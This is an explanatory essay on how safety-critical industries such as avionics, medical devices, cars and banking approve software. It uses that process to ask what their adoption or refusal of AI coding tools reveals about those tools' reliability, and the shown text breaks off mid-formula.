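# What adoption in safety-critical software engineering reveals about AI coding reliability

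## Safety-critical software, its approval and AI coding tools

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill, injure or cause very large losses. It moves the control surfaces of an airliner, meters the drug in a hospital pump and controls when a car brakes by itself. Banking and trading software is included because its faults can cause very large financial losses, though they rarely hurt anybody physically. In 2012 a faulty software release cost the US broker Knight Capital some $460 million in about 45 minutes.

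Companies that make safety-critical software work slowly, document nearly everything, and in most of these industries answer to an outside assessor. AI companies work very differently, and they now use their own products to write most of their code. Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, subject to engineers' approval, as EconoTimes reported in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Outside the AI companies the share is probably lower, though nobody measures it well. Technology professionals who answered a survey by the code-quality firm Sonar put it at 42% on average for 2025, including code that AI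 only helped write.

A maker of flight controls can't release a bug fix within hours, as an AI company often can for a chat app. If AI coding tools (language models that write, change, test or review code) are as good as those shares suggest, one might expect firms to use them on software for cockpits, pumps, brakes and payment systems too. If those firms avoid the tools, perhaps they have noticed something about reliability that AI companies can ignore. Whether that inference holds depends a good deal on how firms build and approve this software, because the process determines where they could use a tool and what would catch its mistakes.

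### One dose limit, from requirement to test

Engineers designing a hypothetical infusion pump, a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, begin by identifying what could go wrong. A nurse who types 100 millilitres an hour instead of 10 could kill a patient on morphine. So the engineers write a requirement that the pump shall not start at any rate above the limit stored for the selected drug.

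Aircraft engineers would call this a high-level requirement, because it specifies what the software must do but not how. They derive low-level requirements from it. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, a guide from a German maker of code-analysis tools, defines a low-level requirement as one that a programmer can turn into source code with no further information. For the pump, such a requirement might be to check, before the motor starts, that the stored table of limits is not corrupted and that the requested rate does not exceed the limit. The code is then close to a single line, `if (table_ok && rate <= limit)`.

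Engineers number each of these items and keep a record that links the high-level requirement to the low-level one, the low-level one to the function, and the function to its tests. This is called traceability. Engineers can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented, and backwards to find code that no requirement explains, which matters because the software must do its intended job and nothing else. Andrew Longhurst, who runs the software supplier Wittenstein high integrity systems, says in Aerospace Testing International that every line of aircraft code must link back to a specific requirement, and that engineers must test every requirement.

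The testers work from the requirement. Two tests would run every line of the pump's check, one in which the motor starts and one in which it doesn't. For the most critical aircraft software that isn't enough. There the engineers must reach modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the limit is 10 millilitres an hour. The dose check contains two conditions, so it needs three tests:

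| Table of limits | Requested rate | Motor |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10.0 ml/h | Starts |
| Intact | 10.1 ml/h | Stays off |
| Corrupted | 10.0 ml/h | Stays off |

The top two rows differ only in the rate, so they show that the rate matters. The top and bottom rows differ only in the state of the pump's table. A tester who ran only two tests could easily have skipped the corrupted table, and the engineers were worried about a pump that would use one as if it were sound.

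MC/DC is one kind of structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. Because nobody can test every input, AbsInt describes coverage as a way to make sure testing is rigorous and sufficient. But full coverage doesn't guarantee that the requirements are complete. If nobody wrote a requirement for the button that gives the patient an extra dose on demand, all three tests can pass with 100% coverage and the pump can still deliver an overdose. That would be an escaped defect, a fault that every check misses and that reaches the product in use. It would originate in the requirements, before any person or tool wrote code. This is one reason engineers in these industries talk about verification, which includes review, analysis and sometimes mathematical proof as well as tests.

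For the more critical software, someone other than the author must review the work, on the theory that an author who misread the requirement will misread it again while checking. Likewise, if one AI model writes both the pump's function and its tests, a single misreading of the requirement can affect both, and the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

Longhurst notes that verifying the most critical aircraft software frequently takes more resources than writing it, and that MC/DC is a main driver of cost and schedule. A tool that only speeds up coding therefore often leaves the larger part of the work unchanged.

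### Integrity levels and the people who check them

Only some aircraft software gets this treatment. Each standard has integrity levels, which depend on the harm a failure could do and determine how much evidence the maker must produce. The letters can confuse newcomers because A is the most demanding level in aviation but the least demanding in medicine and cars.

| Standard | What it covers | Levels, least to most demanding | Who checks |
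|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Airborne software | E, D, C, B, A | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the US, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Class A, B, C | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US; in the EU, mostly "notified bodies", private assessors that governments designate |
| ISO 26262 | Electronics and software in road vehicles | ASIL A, B, C, D | Assessors independent of the project, from the company itself or from a firm it hires |
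| IEC 61508 | Industrial control and protection systems | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | Independent assessors, who at SIL 4 must come from a separate organisation |

Longhurst's examples for the aviation levels are flight controls and the autopilot for level A, braking systems for B, flight management systems for C, maintenance data recorders for D, and in-flight entertainment for E. The annex to DO-178C lists 71 objectives for level A, and somebody independent must verify 30 of them. Level D has 26 objectives and level E has none. Structural coverage requirements also decrease, from MC/DC at level A to every decision outcome at level B and every statement at level C. Levels D and E have no structural coverage requirement.

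"AI wrote some software for an aircraft" could therefore refer to the film menu or the elevator controls, which are very different as evidence. Makers also can't freely try new tools on the less critical parts. AbsInt explains that if engineers can't show that software components are isolated from one another, all of them take the level of the worst failure to which the software can contribute. In the pump, the code that displays the hospital's logo would have to meet the dose check's level if a fault in it could overwrite the dose check's memory.

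The pump itself would probably fall in class C under IEC 62304, since an overdose can kill, although a separate hardware device that physically caps the flow might justify a lower class. IEC 62304 makes no demand for MC/DC even in class C. (ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 recommend it most strongly at their top levels.)

EASA's guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), describes DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing compliance, "but not the only means". A manufacturer may propose an alternative if it ensures an equivalent level of safety and EASA approves it for that product. Nearly all manufacturers use DO-178C, though, and those that do must satisfy every objective for the assigned level, submit a specified set of records, and provide further data on request.

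Two details in the EASA guidance make new tools harder to adopt. A firm may keep using processes it built for the previous standard, DO-178B, provided, among other conditions, that it makes no significant change to its development environment. EASA wrote this years before coding agents (AI coding tools that carry out multi-step tasks independently), but adopting one would probably count as a significant change. Also, when a firm modifies software that EASA approved under an earlier standard, its engineers must analyse what the change affects and repeat whatever verification the analysis calls for. Coding agents can quickly edit many files, and each edited file may add to this work.

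US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which don't include ISO 26262. European authorities approve vehicle types before sale, and ISO 26262 work can be part of the evidence. The main pressure to follow the standard comes from carmakers' contracts with their suppliers and from fear of how a court would view a failure to follow it.

Finance has no equivalent standard for code. Supervisors look at how a bank manages technology as a whole. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires them to identify critical functions, test their systems and report serious incidents, but it does not grade individual pieces of code or specify how thoroughly tests must exercise them. A bank can therefore decide on its own to let AI write payment code, but an avionics supplier cannot do the same for flight controls, so adoption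 in the two industries gives different evidence about AI's reliability.

### Writing code, checking code and running inside the product

News about "AI in medical devices" or "AI in aviation" mixes up three uses of AI. AI can write the software. It can check software by reviewing changes, generating tests or looking for flaws. It can also run inside the finished product, as when a neural network in a scanner marks a suspected tumour or one in a car recognises a pedestrian.

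Only AI that writes or checks code is relevant to the reliability of AI coding. The FDA publishes a long list of AI-enabled medical devices, but a device is listed because the product itself uses AI, and human programmers may have written all the code around it. AI inside a product also poses a different engineering problem from AI that writes code. A neural network in a car encounters new scenes every day, and its makers can't list in advance what it will do in each. An AI coding tool finishes its work before the product ships. It may give a different answer each time someone asks for a pump's dose check, but once the engineers accept one version, that version is ordinary code that behaves the same way on every run, and they can read, trace and test it like any other code.

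Automatically generated safety-critical code long predates language models. Longhurst mentions that engineers sometimes generate flight code automatically from models in tools such as Simulink, a graphical modelling program. These generators translate a precise model by fixed rules, and a firm can collect formal evidence that a generator is trustworthy, a process called tool qualification. A language model works from ordinary prose and has no fixed translation rules to examine.

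Mistakes in writing code also have different consequences from mistakes in checking it. If an AI makes a mistake when writing the dose check, the fault goes into the pump unless a later check removes it. If an AI reviewer added to the existing human checks misses a fault, the humans can still find it, though the reviewer can do harm if people begin to rely on it. Checking is therefore the easier role to adopt, and there is some evidence that it helps. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain. But about two thirds would still have escaped, and no pump maker would accept that from its only reviewer.

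When AI writes code, the difficulty shifts to reviewing it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose. With coding agents, however, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so part of the gain never reached the firms' output. These were ordinary reviews at software firms. Delays could well be worse for safety-critical software, where independent reviewers must also confirm traceability and coverage.

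### What coding agents can do in late 2026

Agents now complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but fail at others that look no harder. The research organisation METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the longest its tasks could measure, as Anthropic reported. METR's headline time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which a system succeeds half the time. In-house figures are lower and more uneven. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those worth four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25%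 of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, which is much closer to product engineering. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better delegation could explain some of the rise. The researchers still complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test in which the research group gave six models, including the leading Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee.

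## What it means for AI coding to be reliable

An AI coding tool can be reliable in one sense and not in another. When people call a tool reliable, they most often confuse four quantities, all of which matter as a software change for the infusion pump moves from an engineer's request to a hospital ward.

| Quantity | What it measures | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The share of assigned tasks that the tool completes | Benchmark makers, AI companies, and firms that log their own tasks |
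| Defect chance, p | The chance that one change contains a serious defect before anyone checks it | The firm, if it records what its checks find |
| Escaped defects | Serious defects that every check missed | The firm, slowly, from problems in the field |
| Failure rate in use | Dangerous failures per hour of operation | Operators and regulators, after many copies have run for a long time |

Task success differs from the chance of a defect because most failed tasks do no harm. If a coding agent gives up, or hands over code that won't compile, nobody ships the result. A dangerous change looks finished and passes the tests but, for example, mishandles a corrupted table of dose limits. So OpenAI's 46% figure for two-to-four-hour tasks doesn't mean that the other 54% of its agents' changes were unsafe, or that the 46% were safe.

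Defects also vary in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes most failures of AI agents as benign and some as catastrophic, so a pump maker can learn little about the worst failures from an average over all of them. Therefore, p covers only defects that could hurt somebody, not a misspelled label on the pump's screen.

### How many defects escape

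The number of serious defects that reach the product is

escaped defects = N × p × (1 − c)

where N is the number of changes, p is the defect chance, and c is the share of serious defects that reviews, tests and other checks catch. Two hypothetical pump makers can get the same result in different ways.

| | Error-prone tool, strict checks | Better tool, looser checks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes, N | 1,000 | 1,000 |
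| Defect chance, p | 5% | 1% |
| Share caught, c | 99% | 95% |
| Defects written | 50 | 10 |
| Defects caught | 49.5 | 9.5 |
| Defects escaped | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Patients and regulators can't tell these two pumps apart because they see only p(1 − c), which is 0.05% per change in both columns. No amount of field data can separate p from c. Yet p, the number that would show how well the AI writes code, differs fivefold. Engineers inside the two firms have a good idea of p because one team had to repair about 50 defects and the other about 10, but outsiders rarely see such figures. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that aircraft software companies don't publish their internal data, so researchers learn about flaws only when a failure leads to an incident report.

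With an expected half a defect per 1,000 changes, about 61% of such batches will contain no escaped defect if defects escape independently, so one clean release is weak evidence about either firm. A new tool probably changes N and c as well as p. If a coding agent triples the number of changes, p(1 − c) must fall by two thirds to keep the expected number of escaped defects the same. Checks that engineers have tuned for decades to catch human mistakes may also catch a smaller share of an AI's mistakes.

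A defect that escapes testing causes no failure until an input triggers it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The owner of one infusion pump would almost certainly never see such a fault, but a manufacturer with 100,000 pumps running around the clock would see it about 20 times a year. Failure rates also differ between users of identical software, since a ward that only gives saline never runs the code for morphine.

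### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type. Rushby explains how this became a numerical limit, using the example of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures apiece, there are 100 such failures, and each may occur at most about once per billion flight hours.

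No feasible test can confirm a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. A program in a given state always gives the same answer to a given input, but its inputs are unpredictable, so engineers often model software failures as random events with a constant rate λ. The chance of running t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after t hours without a failure, which is λ = ln 20 / t, or about 3/t. If a pump runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, its makers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails at most once per 1,000 hours on average. To claim one failure per billion hours, they would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that an annex to IEC 61508 gives the same figure of three billion hours for continuous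 operation at SIL 4.

Running many copies of a system at once doesn't make it practical to verify very low failure rates by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long such a test would take for a target of one failure in a billion 10-hour flights. The expected wait for the first failure was 1.1 million years with one test system and 114 years with 10,000 in parallel. They added that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten.

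Butler and Finelli also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improving trend. They tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment and found that the last bug that had to be fixed for each program to reach the target would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Frequent bugs show up early, so each later one takes longer to find and its removal improves the program less.

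Alternatively, several teams could write the same program, and the system could use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent failures would, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Three versions from a single AI model would probably fail together even more often, since they all come from the same training data.

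Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what a tester should believe. A tester with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for some period without failing should give even odds that it will run that long again. Even odds of a billion more failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing. A strong prior belief shortens the test, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. A tester who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must more or less start with those odds. Statisticians are still working on ways to learn more from limited evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the most pessimistic forecast that a whole set of prior beliefs would allow.

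Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests because computers have become much cheaper since 1993. Confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on the test oracle, which is whatever decides if each output is right. Three billion simulated hours of pumping are little evidence that the pump is reliable if the oracle contains the same misreading of the dose requirement as the pump.

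All of these limits also apply to code that people write. Nobody has shown by testing that the flight software now in service fails less than once per billion hours, so it would be odd to refuse AI-written code for lack of such a test. But AI does make evidence from testing harder to accumulate. Daniels and Tudor point out that any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free hours, unless engineers can justify keeping the old data. A codebase that agents edit every day may therefore never accumulate many failure-free hours.

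### What process evidence and proof add

DO-178C attaches no failure rates to its integrity levels because its committee didn't trust the available methods for predicting them. Approval depends instead on how the engineers worked and how thoroughly they verified the result. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that regulators in effect required a tiny failure probability, found that nobody could confirm it, and settled for something weaker.

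Daniels and Tudor defend the committee. They think the statistics rest on the false assumption that the chance of failure is constant. Suppose a program mishandles 29 February and someone starts it on 1 March 2016. It will run perfectly for 35,040 hours, then fail on 29 February 2020. A million copies running for one hour each on any other date would also add up to a million hours without failure, but the leap-day fault would remain undetected.

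They rely on the service record and mathematical proof instead of statistics. After nearly 30 years of DO-178B and DO-178C, with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, they know of no aircraft lost in passenger service because software developed to those standards failed to implement its requirements. They also think that proof, which Littlewood and Strigini had thought not yet good enough for any real class of problem, has become practical, and they cite a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick. The organisers planted 48 errors in six automotive functions, and human reviewers, a commercial checking tool and a proof-based tool each found all 48. The proof-based tool was 60 to 80% faster and found one error that nobody had planted. The trial was small and Tudor's company makes that tool, so this is better evidence that proof saves time than that it finds more errors.

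In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. Rushby likewise attributes essentially all flight software failures to bad requirements and none to programming errors. Proof can't rule out such failures, because it shows only that code matches a formal description, and the description can be wrong about the world.

Rushby also explains how evidence of correctness can support a claim about failure rates. The chance that software fails is at most the chance that it is imperfect multiplied by the chance that it fails if it is imperfect. Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and require enough testing to show, typically, less than one failure per 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on verification to make imperfection unlikely. Rushby doubts that this meets their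 target of one in a billion. Judging by known incidents, he thought recent aircraft software might fail about once per 10 million hours, or more often. This rough estimate from 2011 suggests that process evidence can support much lower failure rates than testing alone, but not as low as the target.

The record also comes from software that people wrote, or that fixed-rule generators produced from people's models. Some of it should carry over to AI-written code, since traceability, review and MC/DC testing examine the code whoever wrote it. But Littlewood and Strigini showed how little a record supports even among similar projects. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11 in 12, and nobody has a measure of how similar the eleventh project must be. Rushby says that nobody knows exactly how well DO-178B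 works or why, and he attributes some of the success to the companies' long experience and safety culture. If the software was reliable mainly because of the checks, a change of author matters little, but if it was reliable mainly because of careful programmers, the record supports AI-written code much less, even when the paperwork is identical.

### Consistency, predictability and changing models

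Averages also hide the pattern of a tool's mistakes. Two tools could each write a correct change 99.9% of the time. One might make its mistakes at random, while the other always fails on code that measures elapsed time across the night when the clocks go back and gets everything else right.

The tool with the blind spot is perfectly consistent, meaning that the same request always leads to the same outcome. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which takes its criteria from safety-critical engineering, measures consistency by running each task several times and calculating (2q − 1)², where q is the share of successful runs. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The tool with the blind spot scores exactly 1 and the random one about 0.996. Yet the random tool's mistakes are easier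 to handle. Engineers can ask it three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the chance of a wrong result to about three in a million, whereas the tool with the blind spot will produce wrong clock code all three times.

Real coding agents fall between the two. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues to fix. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs. The strongest agent, built on the model Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of issues on a single try, but only 49.1% on every one of five tries. If every issue had had the same 63.5% chance of being solved, the agent would have solved only about 10% of them on all five tries. So there was a large group of issues that the agent nearly always solved, and another that it solved only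 some of the time.

In other tests, too, the same agent passed a task on one run and failed it on another. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on each of 32 cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16. Turning off the model's random sampling doesn't eliminate this variation, because small differences remain in how servers carry out the arithmetic. With sampling off, 113 of 980 tasks in *WatchPoint* (2026) changed between pass and fail across two runs. None of these experiments used the strongest commercial models, which may vary less.

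Inconsistency does little harm in a tool that writes code, since engineers keep only one version, and it can even help. A weaker agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of issues on one try and 52.9% within five, so a firm with good checks could try again when the first attempt fails. Inconsistency does more harm in a tool that reviews code, since it might catch a dose error in one run and miss it in the next.

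Predictability is a separate property, and it determines how much the blind spot matters. If engineers know about the blind spot, they can write the clock code themselves, which makes the tool that has it the better of the two. A short trial may not reveal it. If one request in 1,000 concerns the clocks, a trial of 500 requests has about a 61% chance of including none of them, and it takes about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the fault goes undetected, it will have no effect until one night of the year, when it will affect every pump in the country at once.

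An AI coding tool might warn users of a likely failure by reporting low confidence. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, from discrimination, which means that confidence is higher on successes than on failures. A tool that succeeds on 99.9% of requests and reports 99.9% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which requests will fail. The researchers tested 15 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, on customer-service tasks and general assistant tasks. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general assistant tasks. The models handled simulated technical faults well, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without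 changing its meaning, which is a concern for anyone who plans to give them written requirements.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a lot but reliability rose only a little. Neither benchmark is a programming test, and both companies have released stronger models since, so the numbers may not hold for today's coding agents. The distinction between accuracy and reliability still applies. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if nobody can foresee which tenth of its tasks an agent will get wrong, it can still help a person with their work, but it isn't fit to work alone.

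Engineers can learn where a tool fails only while the tool stays the same, and vendors update their models often. Suppose an update fixes the clock problem and raises the average from 99.9% to 99.95%, but the new model mishandles unit conversions in children's doses. The engineers keep writing clock code by hand and trust the tool with the conversions, so the pump may be more dangerous despite the higher average.

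Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive models on 164 short programming problems. They use "negative flip" for a task that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The older models solved 43 to 125 of the problems, and each newer model failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% in every pair. The models were small and far weaker than those behind commercial coding agents, and larger models may lose less. No single warning sign predicted negative flips across all tasks and updates.

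A firm can test for such losses before it switches, and *ReCatcher* (2025) offers one method for code generation. Aviation goes further. Under DO-330, the tool qualification guidance that accompanies DO-178C, a firm must analyze which earlier evidence still holds and then requalify a tool that has changed (Zietsman, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026). Alternatively, the firm can freeze one version of the model for as long as the vendor keeps offering it.

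## What a decision to adopt or refuse AI can reveal

Suppose a pump maker won't let an AI coding tool write its dose check. An outsider who can't see the firm's defect records might take the refusal as a sign that the tool makes too many serious mistakes. Economists would call this an argument from revealed preference, which means inferring what people value or believe from their choices rather than their statements.

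The approach began in 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics, largely because economists thought nobody could measure it, and to derive consumer demand from observable choices alone (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). This works only if choices are consistent. A shopper who buys tea when the shop also has coffee shouldn't buy coffee on another day when the shop has both.

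Later critics, including the economist Amartya Sen, objected that this leaves out motives. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that the theory defines consistency as a property of the choices themselves, whatever the chooser was trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness, but she would have taken the apple if there had been an orange too. Anyone who concluded that she dislikes apples would be wrong. Choices can also mislead observers when the chooser has a false belief. Beck retells the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, and who will probably not do so again. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) compares preferences and beliefs to electrons, which are real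 although nobody observes them directly. On this view, a choice is evidence about a belief, and an observer can misread it.

So a choice depends on the chooser's options, information and aims, and an observer who wants to learn about one of them has to know the other two. Economists often take the information for granted and work out the aims. The argument about AI goes the other way. It assumes that a pump maker doesn't want to kill patients, works out from its decision what the firm believes about the tool, and then takes the belief to be correct. Written out, the argument has four premises:

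1. These firms bear the cost of software failures.
2. They know how reliable the tool is.
3. They are free to adopt it or refuse it.
4. What they adopt matches what outsiders want to measure.

If all four conditions hold, adoption by these firms tracks the reliability of AI coding tools. Each condition holds for only some firms.

### Who pays when the software fails

Firms that lose more when their software fails have more reason to find out whether a tool is safe before they rely on it, which is the main reason to look at safety-critical industries. Knight Capital lost its own money when a software release went wrong in 2012, carmakers pay for recalls, and pump makers face lawsuits. A chat app company loses much less when a bug annoys its users.

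However, the firm rarely pays for all the harm. A patient who dies of an overdose loses far more than any court will make the pump maker pay, and the maker pays nothing if nobody traces the death to the software. A bank whose payment system fails for a day seldom compensates customers for their lost time. Such a firm may adopt a tool it would refuse if it had to pay the full cost.

Firms that would pay only part of the cost of an accident are too willing to adopt AI. Their adoption is therefore weaker evidence that a tool is reliable, and their refusal is stronger evidence that it isn't. If a firm that would pay only half the cost still turns the tool down, its engineers probably have serious doubts about it.

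Personal ethics can distort the evidence the other way. Sen used "commitment" to mean doing what one thinks is right even when one would not be worse off doing otherwise. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes him as writing that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". An engineer who feels responsible for patients may refuse a risky tool even though her employer would never pay for an accident, and her refusal is then good evidence. But she might also refuse a tool that makes fewer mistakes than her colleagues, because she thinks a person should write this kind of code, and an outsider would see the same refusal in both cases.

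### How much the firm knows

A firm that records what its checks find can learn a lot about a tool quickly. If the checks find 50 serious defects in the first 1,000 changes, the tool's true rate of serious defects is probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Safety-critical firms are better placed than most to collect such data, because their standards already require them to document their reviews and tests.

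The firm knows much less about the defects its checks miss, which may take years to show up. Firms also often rely on impressions instead of records. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR's follow-up estimated that returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, although both estimates were compatible with a slowdown (Dubach). METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain, because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

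That refusal is a strong revealed preference for working with AI, perhaps because it is faster or spares developers tedious work, but it doesn't show how many serious defects the code contains. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in May, they reported a median speed-up of three times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speed-ups. If skilled developers can misjudge their own speed, which they experience every day, their impressions of rare defects are very weak evidence.

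Careful buyers can misjudge a product, as hospitals did when they bought a tool from the health-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. This was AI running inside a product, not AI writing code, but the lesson about buyers carries over. For a while, the hospitals' adoption was evidence only that the tool had done well in tests.

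People within a firm can also disagree about AI, and managers may buy a tool that their engineers distrust. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2025 survey of software developers in which 51% of professionals used AI tools daily, while 47% said they somewhat or highly mistrusted them. A developer can benefit from a tool she doesn't trust if she checks everything it produces, so usage figures are not a direct measure of trust.

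Continued use of a tool is better evidence than a launch announcement, because a firm that still uses it after two years and a couple of bad incidents knows more about it than a firm in its first month. Even then, the firm's experience may be with a model that the vendor has since replaced.

### Whether the firm could have chosen otherwise

Some people think firms' freedom to choose isn't a real problem, because a good enough tool would spread anyway. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that people who blame slow adoption on the time that technologies take to spread are making excuses for missing capabilities. He noted that skilled immigrants find work quickly, and argued that an AI that was really as capable would be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read the company's files in minutes, and the company could copy an instance it had already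 vetted instead of taking a chance on another new hire. He made an exception for coding, where AI was already providing a lot of value, but his reasoning extends naturally to avionics. A supplier can bring in a contract programmer within weeks and put her code through the usual checks, so by his reasoning it should be able to do the same with a coding agent.

A supplier could hire a mediocre programmer with no extra paperwork but face months of it to adopt an excellent coding agent. The supplier's approved process already covers programmers, whereas the agent would probably count as a significant change to the development environment under EASA's guidance.

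Narayanan and Kapoor offer the rival explanation that adoption in high-stakes areas is slow because of safety limits, which regulators often enforce. They reviewed about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old methods. Regulators write rules because they worry about failures, so regulation isn't entirely separate from reliability. But most of the rules that bind avionics suppliers predate language models, so a supplier's compliance with them is little evidence of how well today's models write code.

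Other pressures push firms to adopt AI. Managers set targets for its use, and some staff respond by using it more, whether or not it helps. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use after employees gamed it by running agents excessively, according to *Coders are refusing to work without AI* (2026). A bank that fears falling behind may adopt a tool that doesn't yet pay for itself, because its rivals have adopted it or because it expects to need the experience later. Habit works against adoption, and *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) cites research in which developers often abandoned tools that didn't fit their existing practices, regardless of what the tools could do.

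These pressures make a firm's decision harder to interpret, but it is still useful evidence, especially if the firm acted against them. An avionics supplier that accepts extra paperwork to use a coding agent must expect a lot from the agent. If a bank's chief executive keeps praising AI but the bank bans it from the payment system, somebody there has probably seen something worrying.

### What exactly the firm adopted

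A firm that lets a coding agent write its flight controls is adopting AI for the kind of work outsiders want to know about, but firms seldom do this, or at least seldom announce it. When firms say they use AI, they usually mean for test scripts, internal websites or in-flight film menus. *Generation and Verification* (2026) reports that in a pilot at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, developers used the assistant's checking function more than any other, and ran it on existing code as well as on code the assistant had generated. A headline that AUMOVIO had "adopted AI coding" would be accurate but would mislead most readers about how its developers used the assistant.

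AI companies draw similar lines inside their own products. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that an automated tool called Claude Tag now lands 65% of the product engineering changes for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But people still review critical changes by hand, and the team relies on automated review mainly for what Willison calls the "outer layers" of the product. The 65% figure is therefore weak evidence of how far the team trusts AI with the critical parts.

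When a firm allows AI in some of its code but not the rest, where it draws the line is useful evidence. Two firms that make different decisions may differ in their lawyers, customers and management, but within one firm the lawyers and managers are the same, so the difference comes more from the code and the tool. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* asks for experts to review security-sensitive code and expects the balance between trust and checking to change with each model. If an outsider could watch one firm allow AI in riskier code over several years, that would probably be more informative than any survey of how many firms "use AI".

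### The sum behind the decision

A firm that wanted to decide rationally would compare what the tool saves with everything it costs. For one change to the software, it should adopt the tool if

S > V + E + p(1 − c)L

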